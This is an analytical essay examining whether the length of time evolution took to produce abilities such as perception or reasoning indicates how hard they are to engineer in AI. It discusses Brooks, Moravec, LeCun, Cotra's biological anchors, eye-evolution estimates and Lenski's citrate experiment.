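# Does the time evolution took to produce an ability show how hard it is to engineer?

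## The argument from evolutionary time

In the argument from evolutionary time, how long an ability took to evolve is evidence of how hard it is to engineer in artificial intelligence (AI). Animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve their senses and their control of movement, while the step from apes to humans took a few million. Several AI researchers have concluded that perceiving and moving make up most of the work of building an intelligent machine, and that getting from a machine as capable as an animal to one as capable as a person would take little more work. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec made the best-known versions of the argument in the late 1980s, and prominent researchers still reason similarly.

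Abilities evolve by natural selection. Organisms differ in ways that their offspring inherit, and the variants that leave more offspring become common over many generations. Any two living groups have a last common ancestor, the most recent species from which both descend. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived six or seven million years ago and was neither a human nor a chimpanzee. The dates below are round figures, and the oldest are uncertain by tens of millions of years or more.

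| Event | Years ago | Time since then, as a share of the time since the first nervous systems |
|---|---|---|
| First life | at least 3.5 billion | – |
| First nervous systems | about 600 million | 100% |
| First vertebrates | about 520 million | 87% |
| First mammals | about 225 million | 38% |
| Split from chimpanzees | about 6 million | 1% |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 0.05% |
| Writing | about 5,000 | 0.0008% |

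Brooks, who was building small mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a chronology of this kind in *Intelligence without Representation*, written in 1987 and published in 1991. He put single-celled life at 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates at 550 million, mammals at 250 million, the immediate predecessors of the great apes at 18 million and humans in roughly their present form at 2.5 million. (The last date is nearer the age of the genus *Homo* than of people with modern anatomy.) Writing followed less than 5,000 years ago, and expert knowledge in the last few hundred years. Copies of the paper differ on the date of agriculture, with some giving 19,000 years ago and others 10,000. The smaller figure is close to what archaeologists find, and the difference doesn't affect the argument. From these dates Brooks concluded that language, problem solving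 and reason are "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant the ability to move about in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

Moravec's version of the argument appeared in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay critical of him, reproduces the main passage. Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", a trick perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people have not yet mastered it, and it seems difficult only because they do it badly. He restated the point in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), using chess as his example of a recent skill. He argued that people had not known how poorly they played until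 machines began to compete with them.

Brooks counted the time that passed before an ability appeared, and took a long wait as a sign of difficulty, whereas Moravec counted mainly the time since it appeared. Moravec took an ability's evolutionary age, meaning how long ago it first arose in our line of ancestors, as a sign of how thoroughly selection has refined it, and so of how high a standard a machine has to meet. On his view, humans are very good at seeing and poor at chess. As a check that did not depend on dates, he compared the circuits that detect edges and motion in the retina with computer vision programs doing similar work, and estimated that matching the circuits would take a billion computations per second.

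### Three premises and a conclusion

Setting the argument out in full requires two definitions. Animal-level AI is a machine that perceives, moves and learns in the physical world about as well as a typical mammal or bird. Human-level AI is a machine that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument then has three premises:

1. Timing premise: the time evolution took to reach an ability reflects how hard the ability was for evolution.
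2. Transfer premise: what was hard for evolution is hard for engineers, and what was easy for evolution is easy for them.
3. Route premise: engineers must reach animal-level abilities before human-level ones.

Conclusion: most of the work of building human-level AI comes before animal-level AI, and the gap between the two is small.

Together, the timing and transfer premises rank perception and movement as the hardest abilities to engineer and abstract reasoning as among the easiest. They do not settle the order in which machines will gain these abilities, but someone who held only these two premises would expect abstract reasoning to come first. This is roughly what Moravec saw in the computers of the 1980s, which could play checkers and take intelligence tests at an adult level but could not match a one-year-old at perception and mobility. AI researchers now call this observation Moravec's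 paradox.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the route premise. If engineers must achieve animal-level ability first, those who achieve it have finished the hard part. Moravec treated this route as a plan as well as a prediction. He argued that natural intelligence had evolved in small steps through a chain of viable organisms, and that robots could follow an accelerated version of the same course without any great theoretical insight. Brooks likewise wanted to build simple but complete artificial creatures first and add to them.

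Moravec argued that human reasoning works only because older, mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it. That raises the question of what the checkers programs had achieved without such knowledge. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* draws on his claim to suggest that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without all the older machinery. If so, the 100,000 years in which people have reasoned abstractly do not measure how hard reasoning is to engineer. According to the essay, the reasoning programs Moravec admired, such as the 1970s planner STRIPS, solved problems like stacking blocks but failed outside narrow domains with fully specified rules. This is a good objection to the claim that reasoning is easy for a computer starting from nothing, but a weaker objection to the conclusion about the gap. If reasoning is a small addition to an animal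 brain, a machine that already had the equivalent of an animal brain might still need only a small addition to reason.

### The arithmetic of a proportional reading

The simplest way to estimate the gap between animal-level and human-level AI is to treat difficulty as proportional to time. Nervous systems arose about 600 million years ago, and the human line split from the chimpanzee line about 6 million years ago. The human step therefore took 1% of the time and, on this assumption, 1% of the work. By the transfer premise, it would also be 1% of the work for engineers. If AI research needed 70 years to reach animal-level AI, those years would be 99% of the job, and the last 1% would take 70/99 of a year, or about eight and a half months.

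This is cruder than anything Brooks or Moravec wrote, but it makes the assumptions visible, including the choice of starting point. Counting from the first life shrinks the human step to 0.17% of the total, while counting from the first mammals raises it to 2.7%. Moravec's own figures, 100,000 years of abstract thought against a billion years of experience, give 0.01%. The largest percentage is 270 times the smallest, but all are small, so a defender of the argument could fairly reply that the exact figure does not matter.

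The assumption of proportionality matters more. It requires a million years of selection on early worms to have produced as much progress towards intelligence as a million years of selection on apes, and an engineer's work to divide in the same ratio. A more careful defender would drop the percentages and claim only that the steps evolution took quickly were probably easy. That would leave a rough ranking of steps by difficulty, without dates, which would still depend on the timing and transfer premises.

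### The older argument from feasibility

Writers on AI also use evolution to support a more basic claim, that people can build human-level AI at all. Moravec argued this as early as 1976 by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and brains likewise show that intelligence is possible. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical and non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, then we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

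Chalmers's second premise covers a lot of ground, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divided it up. In paraphrase, their version runs:

The argument starts from the premise that evolution produced human intelligence. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long. The conclusion is that engineers will build it before too long.

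Shulman and Bostrom used "non-hard" to mean, roughly, that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. They accepted step 1′ and granted step 4′. The difficulty with step 2′ is that every civilisation, however lucky, will find that evolution produced it. Step 3′ depends on optimism about engineers, and they noted that evolution cannot supply the evidence for that optimism. They added that someone optimistic enough would not need the evolutionary argument, because they could expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. The transfer premise has the same weakness, because it is also a claim about engineers, and fossil dates are not evidence about engineers.

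A second form of the feasibility argument replaces 3′ with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun the relevant part of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate of the computing power this would take. They put the number of neurons in all living insects at about 10²⁴, raised the figure to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals, and imagined simulating a billion years of that many neurons in one year. With a simple model that uses 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, this would take about 10³⁷ operations per second. Considering models that need less computation, as well as more detailed ones, widened their range to between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they judged that another century of hardware progress at the historical rate would not close the gap. A cleverly designed search might reduce the requirement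 by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they could find no good basis for choosing among these figures.

A person can accept the feasibility argument and reject the argument from evolutionary time, or the reverse. The feasibility argument uses only the fact that evolution succeeded, and bears on the whole distance to human-level AI, while the argument from evolutionary time uses the intervals between evolution's successes to judge how that distance divides. The feasibility argument also has no equivalent of the route premise, because, as Shulman and Bostrom observed, it leaves open whether engineers will follow evolution's path. Someone could consistently think that human-level AI is achievable this century and that machines will do a lawyer's job before they can do a squirrel's. Someone could also consistently think that human-level AI would follow soon after animal-level AI, and that animal-level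 AI is 200 years away.

### The same dates read the other way

Someone new to the timeline might well draw the opposite conclusion to Brooks's. Life existed for more than three billion years before any species could write or do mathematics, and only one lineage ever developed these abilities, as one would expect if human-level intelligence were very hard to produce. The physicist Brandon Carter built a well-known argument on how late this intelligence appeared. Shulman and Bostrom described an extreme case they called Hard Intelligence, in which workable designs for intelligence are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level minds.

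Both readings accept the same dates but differ over what was happening during the long stretch before the last six million years. Brooks thinks evolution was doing the difficult part then, and that the rest followed easily. On the late-arrival reading, animals had good eyes, limbs and memories for a very long time without going further, because the next step depended on rare luck. The short interval at the end does not obviously decide between these readings, because it shows how long the change took in the one lineage where it happened, but not how many lineages with a similar start never made it. In slides on the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants, Shulman leaves both possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from animals like these, or it may be a hard step beyond them, meaning a chance event so unlikely that its average waiting time exceeds the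 period in which a planet can support life. A third possibility in the slides is that the ancestor these animals share with us happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

Defending the timing premise therefore requires a reason, beyond the dates in the table, to count the last interval as a measure of difficulty and to discount the long delay before it.

### Who uses the argument now

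Richard Sutton holds a view very close to Moravec's. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping to found reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn by trial and error from rewards. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He called language "just a small veneer on the surface", which is nearly Moravec's word for reasoning. Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, and that we should be trying to explain what makes humans special. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic are too complicated for anyone to reason out alone and have to be copied from elders. Sutton agreed with the account but thought it "a small thing on top of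 basic trial-and-error learning", adding that we were animals before we had language.

Sutton drew on the order of events in evolution and the idea that the abilities we share with other animals make up most of intelligence, but he gave no dates or percentages. His view is close to the conclusion of the argument from evolutionary time, but he does not base it on the length of the intervals. He does not always treat the human part as so small. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts large language models, the programs trained to predict text that underlie today's chatbots, at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

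Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and for many years the head of AI research at Meta, is the best-known defender of the route premise. In a February 2023 post, he said that cat-level and dog-level AI would have to come before human-level AI. A year later, in remarks reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he compared the size of a cat's brain with that of the largest language models. A cat has about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections, and the largest models had about that many adjustable parameters. He asked why they were not as smart as a cat. Language Log replied that a biological connection is far more complicated than a parameter, so equal counts may mean little, and that cats cannot summarise the news.

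LeCun has also suggested how long the step from animal-level to human-level intelligence might take. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), he expected to know within six or seven years whether researchers were on a good path to animal-level intelligence, with human-level intelligence to follow, with luck, "within the decade". The wording is loose, but it resembles the argument's conclusion that reaching animal-level intelligence will take a long time and going from there to human level will take much less. The notes to *EP20* (2025), a December episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, summarize his position as that the hardest problem in AI is to reach the level of a dog.

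His 2026 statements are more guarded about reaching human intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him telling an audience on April 1 that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He thought that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence, and that the problem was almost certainly harder than people thought.

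LeCun's reasons for putting animals first have little to do with evolutionary dates. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he explained that a program can learn to predict text because there are finitely many possible words, so it can assign a probability to each. Nobody knows how to do the same for all possible next frames of a video. He wants a machine to learn simplified representations of a scene that leave out what the machine cannot predict, and to use them to predict and plan. This is a claim about what is hard for engineers, and it could be right even if the timing premise were false. If some other method turned out to handle video well, the claim could be wrong, but fossil dates would not help us find that out.

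## What evolutionary time measures

How long an ability took to evolve can depend on several things besides how hard it was to produce. Life existed for about three billion years before any animal had an eye that could form an image, and eyes have continued to evolve for more than 500 million years since. Animals also differ enormously in population size and in how fast they breed, so a million years of evolution in shrimps includes far more births, deaths and mutations than a million years in apes. Some of the time before the first image-forming eye may have had little to do with eyes, since large active animals need oxygen that the early oceans lacked.

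"Evolutionary time" therefore conflates four quantities: the time until an ability first appeared, the time over which evolution then refined it, the number of organisms and generations involved, and the time spent waiting for outside conditions. Brooks reasoned from the time until an ability appeared, and Moravec from the time available for refinement. Dates alone do not show how many organisms were involved or how much of the time was spent waiting.

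It is also hard to tell from an ability's age how long evolution spent refining it. Once an organ is good enough for an animal's way of life, selection mostly removes harmful mutations, and the design can stay much the same for a very long time. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares ATP synthase, the molecule that makes the chemical fuel of cells, with nerve cells. ATP synthase is over 1.5 billion years old and may work at close to perfect efficiency. Nerve cells are perhaps 600 million years old, yet by his estimate the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. The difference in age, a factor of two or three, hardly explains a gap that large. Yudkowsky notes that all metabolism depends on ATP synthase, so selection for its efficiency was unusually strong.

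### Four kinds of step

The time until an ability first appeared is also ambiguous, because evolution can be slow for different reasons. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes four kinds of step that life might have taken from dead matter to people. The last two columns of the table below follow from his definitions.

| Kind of step | What happens | What a long wait suggests | What a short wait suggests |
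|---|---|---|---|
| Enable | Life waits for some outside condition to change | The condition changed late | The condition changed early or already held |
| Delay | A process runs for a roughly fixed time | The process is slow | The process is quick |
| Try-try | Evolution searches for a rare solution, with a constant chance of success per unit of time | The solution is probably hard to find | The solution is easy to find, or the search was lucky |
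| Try-once | A system falls into one state and stays there, and the state may or may not be the right one | Nothing about the odds | Nothing about the odds |

The timing premise suits try-try steps best, but even there a single waiting time is weak evidence. Suppose the chance of success is λ per million years. The average wait is then 1/λ million years, but actual waits vary widely. If we know only that one such step took a time *t*, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.27*t* to 40*t*. For the six million years since the human line split from the chimpanzee line, the range is 1.6 million to about 240 million years. The calculation also assumes that someone would have been there to record the wait however long it lasted, which is not true of a step that produces the observers.

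Delay steps also give the premise some support, though of a different sort. A long series of small, easy improvements takes a predictable time, and Hanson notes that a sequence of easy try-try steps looks much like a delay. Such a series might be a lot of work for evolution even though no single improvement is difficult.

Try-once steps pose the biggest problem for the argument. An early nervous system might have settled into one of many possible layouts, only a few of which later species could extend into a large brain. This might have taken a few thousand years, and the odds of a good layout might have been one in a million. If something similar happened among the early apes, then six million years measures how long evolution took to build on the lucky outcome, but not how unlikely that outcome was.

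### An eye in 364,000 generations

The best-known attempt to work out how fast evolution could produce a complex organ, if selection favoured it steadily, is Nilsson and Pelger's *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994). They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a protective layer above and dark pigment below, and drew a sequence of shapes that ends in a camera eye with a focused lens. The patch sinks into a cup, the cup's opening narrows, and a lens forms in the opening. Each shape detects slightly more spatial detail than the one before.

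They then divided the sequence into changes of 1% in some length, width or protein density, and counted 1,829 of them. Compounded, these amount to 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about an 80-million-fold change in a single quantity. To estimate the rate of change, they multiplied three deliberately low numbers: they assumed that half of the variation in a trait is heritable, that individuals typically differ from the average by 1%, and that selection has an intensity of 0.01. The product is 0.00005, a change of 0.005% per generation. Solving 1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹ gives *n* ≈ 364,000 generations. Small sea animals often breed once a year, so on these assumptions an eye could evolve in less than 364,000 years.

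Critics have found several limits to the estimate. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that it comes from a theoretical model, although people often describe it as a simulation. No virtual animals competed, and Nilsson and Pelger chose the path in advance. Real populations can get stuck on a design that is better than similar ones but not the best available. Dov Rhodes studied this problem in a 2007 undergraduate thesis at Indiana University, using genetic algorithms (programs that evolve solutions by mutation and selection). He concluded that a method like Nilsson and Pelger's underestimates the time by a factor of at least five, according to the thesis abstract, which appears in Pos-Darwinista's *Rhodes detona a pesquisa de Nilsson e Pelger* (2013). Five times 364,000 years is still only about 1.8 million years. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*,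 which describes an online tool for varying the model's assumptions, reports preliminary support for the original result but cautions that the result may cover only the eye's geometry.

That last limit matters most here. The calculation starts with a patch of working light-sensitive cells and ends with a sharp image on the retina. It leaves out the evolution of the nerves and brain that use the image to locate food. Anyone building a machine that sees can buy the part that Nilsson and Pelger modelled, because it is a camera. Their estimate does not indicate how long the rest took to evolve.

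Even so, the calculation shows how much the four quantities can differ. If it is roughly right, the whole optical sequence could have evolved more than a thousand times in the 500 million years since image-forming eyes appeared, so neither the age of eyes nor the delay before them measures how long an eye takes to shape. The ranking also depends on the unit. The human step took about six million years, roughly 16 times the eye's 364,000. But apes take about 25 years per generation, so the human step took about 240,000 generations, two-thirds of the eye's total. A defender of the argument who wants to rank the two by difficulty has to choose between years and generations, and the fossil record does not settle which to use.

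### Growth on citrate, in fifteen years or nine weeks

Experiments with bacteria allow a more direct test, because biologists can watch an ability arise and then run the process again. In 1988 Richard Lenski set up twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. Members of Lenski's laboratory move one hundredth of each culture into fresh medium every day, as Taylor describes in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

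The medium contains a little glucose, which limits growth, and plenty of citrate, added to bind iron. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. It has a gene, *citT*, for a transporter that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene stays off in oxygen. After about 31,500 generations, or about 15 years, bacteria in one of the twelve populations began to grow on citrate. They had gained an extra copy of *citT* next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on in oxygen. A later mutation improved the ability by helping the cells take back succinate, a useful molecule that the transporter exports in exchange for citrate.

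The experiment has since passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, and the other populations have not evolved the ability. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* that it was still unclear why the ability took so long to evolve and why it had done so only once in 30 years.

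Lenski's group thinks history is a large part of the answer. Zachary Blount revived frozen bacteria from different dates in the successful population and let them evolve again. Those from later dates were more likely to produce citrate users. Blount and Lenski inferred that the population had earlier picked up "potentiating" mutations, which did not themselves allow growth on citrate but made it more likely to evolve. Blount (2011) argued from these results that new abilities may depend especially heavily on such earlier mutations. However, *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that strains built with only the extra *citT* and the succinate mutation can use citrate fully. Those two changes are enough when a biologist inserts them, but evolution apparently could not produce them without the earlier mutations.

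In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) suspected that the conditions of the experiment caused the delay. Lenski's medium lets ordinary bacteria grow on glucose alongside any citrate users. Van Hofwegen and colleagues either gave their bacteria citrate as the only food or added just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth. They waited a week between transfers of the supplemented cultures. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The key mutations arose in as few as 12 generations, and the refinements within 100. Bacteria never evolved the ability to use citrate if the researchers had deleted *citT*.

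Most of the 46 came from a different strain, K-12, but some came from the strain Lenski used. One of these appeared after 63 days in a medium equivalent to his, with weekly transfers. Nine transfers at that dilution amount to roughly 60 generations, compared with 31,500 in the original experiment.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, attribute the difference to the transfer schedule and a broken gene in Lenski's strain. Extra copies of *citT* arise often but are easily lost. With daily transfers, cells that carry them have only a few hours when citrate is the main food left before they must compete for glucose again. A week gives them time to multiply, which makes it more likely that one copy lands next to a suitable switch. The broken gene, which is intact in K-12, is why Lenski's strain also needed the succinate mutation.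 Minnich and Hovde think all twelve flasks would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had started with K-12.

Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog, in passages that Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) reproduces. They accepted the data and objected to the interpretation. Their own 2008 replays had already produced citrate users within weeks when they spread potentiated bacteria on plates where citrate was the food. Rapid evolution of citrate use had never been a goal of the long experiment, and finding conditions that speed it up did not make it any less slow or rare under the original ones. (Part of the quarrel concerned whether the mutants contained "new genetic information", a phrase from the debate over intelligent design, a movement with which Minnich is affiliated. It has no bearing on the timings.)

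Both sides can be right about the timings, which is a problem for the argument from evolutionary time. Closely similar mutations took 31,500 generations in one regime and fewer than 100 in another, so there is no single length of time that citrate use takes to evolve. The wait depends on the starting genes, what else the organism can live on, and how steadily selection favors the first, inefficient version of an ability, and evolutionary dates include none of this information.

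Estimating the average wait requires counting the eleven unsuccessful flasks too. By generation 70,000, they had run for a combined 770,000 generations without success. If all twelve flasks had the same constant chance of success, the best estimate of the average wait would be the total of 801,500 generations divided by one success. That is about 25 times the 31,500 generations that someone who saw only the successful flask would estimate. This calculation is only an illustration, because the chance was not constant if Lenski's group is right about potentiation. For life on Earth, we can observe only one history, in which evolution succeeded, so we have no failures to include in a similar estimate.

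### Counting search effort instead of years

One way to repair the timing premise is to count search effort instead of years. Search effort is the amount of trial and error behind an ability, measured in organisms, generations or computation. Minnich and Hovde, for example, note that Lenski's bacteria had produced about 10¹⁴ cells by the time they used citrate. For life as a whole, Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever existed. A bacterium and an ape count equally in that total, so writers on AI usually count nerve cell activity instead.

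Shulman and Bostrom estimated, as described earlier, that simulating a billion years of activity in 10²⁵ neurons within one year would take about 10³⁷ operations per second with a very simple model of a neuron. That model needs 1,000 operations per second for each neuron. A model that reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically needs 1.2 million, and the most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that, which leads to the top of their range, 10⁴⁴. The bottom of their range, 10³¹, is harder to follow, because their least demanding models need about one operation per second for each neuron, which would give 10³⁴.

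These are rates, and the replay would run for a year, so the total for the central case is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations.

Ajeya Cotra reached a smaller total in a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress and estimates when there will be enough of it. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much would be enough. The evolution anchor is the computation performed in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Sempere (2022) quotes her calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. She took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10,000 operations per second, with 10²¹ of them alive at once. That makes 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons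 appeared.

The two totals differ by a factor of about 3,000, almost entirely because Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the computation happening at any moment is a thousand times higher. Agreement to within a few powers of ten is about as much as anyone could expect from such inputs. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, she gave 65% to anchors based on training a neural network.

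Either figure could be far from the amount of computation an actual rerun would need. Sempere objects that simulating neurons is not enough, because what they do depends on what the animal encounters. A program that learns the board game Go must keep track of the board as well as its own calculations, and a rerun of evolution would likewise have to simulate an environment. That environment might need as little computation as the video game *Minecraft*, which runs on a home computer, or be so detailed that no present supercomputer could handle it. Shulman and Bostrom had raised the same worry but doubted that nature is the best training ground. An artificial environment could reward reasoning directly, and might test a creature's abilities without simulating its whole life.

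They also list inefficiencies in how natural selection produces intelligence, all of which an engineer could avoid. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Much of the selection acts on contests between immune systems and parasites. In dangerous surroundings, animals die before the benefits of an improved ability to learn can outweigh its disadvantages.

Yudkowsky rejects anchors of this kind because, he argues, evolution and engineers use the resource being counted in entirely different ways. He observes that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when we can supply 20 watts to a computer. The mistake is obvious because we know something about how brains and chips use energy. We know much less about how each turns computation into intelligence, and he thinks this makes an equally bad comparison look reasonable.

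He adds that estimating the computation needed to build a mind by rerunning evolution should give a figure that is much too high, rather than one equally likely to be too high or too low. The computation needed depends on how much the builders understand, and understanding accumulates, whereas rerunning evolution is what someone with no idea how to design a mind would do. He made this complaint about a figure of roughly 10⁴³ operations that he recalled from around 2006.

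A defender can accept most of these criticisms and argue that an evolution anchor that is predictably too high could still serve as an upper bound. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method, but values it for the limits it places on the date of advanced AI. The evolution anchor is an upper bound, however, only if a rerun of evolution would usually succeed. If human intelligence needed luck that most planets do not get, then 10⁴¹ operations would cover only one attempt, and most attempts would fail.

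Engineers use far less computation than that. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations, and that the computation available for training has since grown 3.6-fold a year. Six years at that rate multiply the total by about 2,200, so the largest training runs of 2026 should use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, though this extrapolation could easily be several times too high or too low. Better algorithms have also roughly tripled what each operation achieves every year, a gain of about 700-fold over six years. Even with that gain included, the largest runs fall short of Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations by a factor of nearly a trillion.

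The comparison makes the engineers' achievement look somewhat greater than it is, because language models learn from text that people wrote and so start with much that evolution and human culture had already produced. The same problem arises in estimating how much of evolution's search effort went into the human step, which also built on earlier work.

### The human share of the search

The sum is easy to do in neuron-years, where one neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. Suppose that our ancestors since the split from chimpanzees numbered 100,000 at a typical time, with 10¹¹ neurons each. (The human figure is a little below that and the early ancestors had fewer, so this errs on the high side.)

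- Human line: 10⁵ individuals × 10¹¹ neurons × 6 × 10⁶ years = 6 × 10²² neuron-years.
- All animals: 10²⁵ neurons × 6 × 10⁸ years = 6 × 10³³ neuron-years.

Multiplying 1% of the time by a billionth of the neurons gives a human share of 10⁻¹¹, or one part in a hundred billion. Even with a population of 10 million, the most that Shulman and Bostrom allow before farming, the share is still only 10⁻⁹.

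The objection that years are a crude unit appears to make the argument from evolutionary time much stronger, because a better unit shrinks the human step from a hundredth of the total to almost nothing. But that share seems implausibly small. If 70 years of research had brought engineers to animal-level AI, and work divided in proportion to neuron-years, the remaining step to human-level AI would take them about two hundredths of a second.

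Part of the problem is that the total includes every insect that ever lived. Insects have contributed no genes to our line since the two separated more than 500 million years ago, so selection on ants did not help to build the ape brain. Counting only our own ancestors can change the human share completely. A species of small fish with a billion members and ten million neurons each has 10¹⁶ neurons alive at once, the same as our 100,000 apes. If that number were typical of our ancestors since the first nervous systems, the human share would go back up to 1%. The total for all animals is still relevant to how many lineages had a chance to evolve human-level intelligence, but then the lineages that did not are evidence that it was hard to evolve.

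A small part of the computation evolution used may still be a large amount for engineers. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 individuals over six million years perform about 2 × 10³⁴ operations, which is only about two ten-millionths of her total for evolution but a hundred million times the estimated size of the largest training run of 2026. Yudkowsky's objection applies to this number as much as to the full anchor, so the number is not a forecast.

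A deeper problem is that six million years ago our ancestors already had eyes, hands, memories, social lives and large brains. The neuron-years since then measure only the evolution that followed. Blount's replays have the same limitation. Bacteria from late in the successful population could evolve the ability to use citrate within weeks, but those weeks exclude the thousands of generations that had prepared the bacteria for it.

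Defenders of the argument can reply that the extra time is what matters, because their conclusion is about the gap between animal-level and human-level AI. If evolution crossed the corresponding gap quickly from an ape, engineers might cross it quickly from a machine that matches an ape. This reply is fair as long as the machine has whatever made the ape a good starting point, which matching an animal's behaviour does not guarantee. Before any of Lenski's bacteria could feed on citrate, the one of his twelve populations that was close to doing so looked much like the other eleven, and his group found the difference only by reviving frozen samples and running evolution again. Similarly, a machine as capable as a chimpanzee could be close to human-level AI or far from it, and its behaviour might not show which.

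## Hard for evolution and hard for engineers

Even someone who knew exactly how hard each ability was for evolution would need the transfer premise to apply that knowledge to AI. An ability is hard for evolution if natural selection would usually need a great deal of search to produce it from the organisms alive at the time. It is hard for engineers if people would usually need a great deal of research, money and computing power to build a machine with that ability from existing technology. Evolution and engineers start with different materials and search in different ways, so an ability can be hard for one and easy for the other.

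The transfer premise has two parts. The first, that abilities hard for evolution are also hard for engineers, implies that reaching animal-level AI is a big job. The second, that abilities easy for evolution are also easy for engineers, implies that the step from there to human-level AI is small. Evidence for the first part isn't automatically evidence for the second.

Shulman and Bostrom warned that a premise of this kind can beg the question without support from outside the evolutionary record. That support could come from problems that both evolution and engineers have worked on. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a plan to compare the two systematically on 32 problems, from jumping to pumping blood. The group, which researches the future of AI, wanted to know, for example, how long engineers take to go from half of nature's best performance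 to double it. It has published a case study of flight, but no results for the whole list.

### Different constraints, different resources

Evolution works under at least five constraints that engineers do not face. Every intermediate form must survive and reproduce, the body must grow from a single cell, the design must fit in a genome, and energy is scarce. Selection also favours traits that lead to more offspring, whether or not they make an animal more intelligent.

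The human appendix illustrates the first constraint. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on enhancing the human body, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) argue that our ancestors would have been better off without an appendix. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a large one, so evolution cannot remove the organ by shrinking it a little at a time. An engineer can work backwards from the goal and tolerate a long series of prototypes that don't work.

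Organisms grow from cells, which limits the materials they can be made of, because proteins do the building in water, using weak chemical forces. Adding two carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes more than 6.1 electronvolts, about 20 times the energy that a cell gets from breaking down one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that evolution could not produce diamond teeth, and they think the same of titanium skeletons and, probably, fast silicon chips.

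The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A mutation that improved the brain could therefore leave its carrier worse off when food was short. Shulman and Bostrom add that greater intelligence can delay maturity. They also point out that much of evolution's effort may have gone into problems that engineers can skip. For example, the molecules that supply cells with energy had to evolve, while engineers can use mains electricity.

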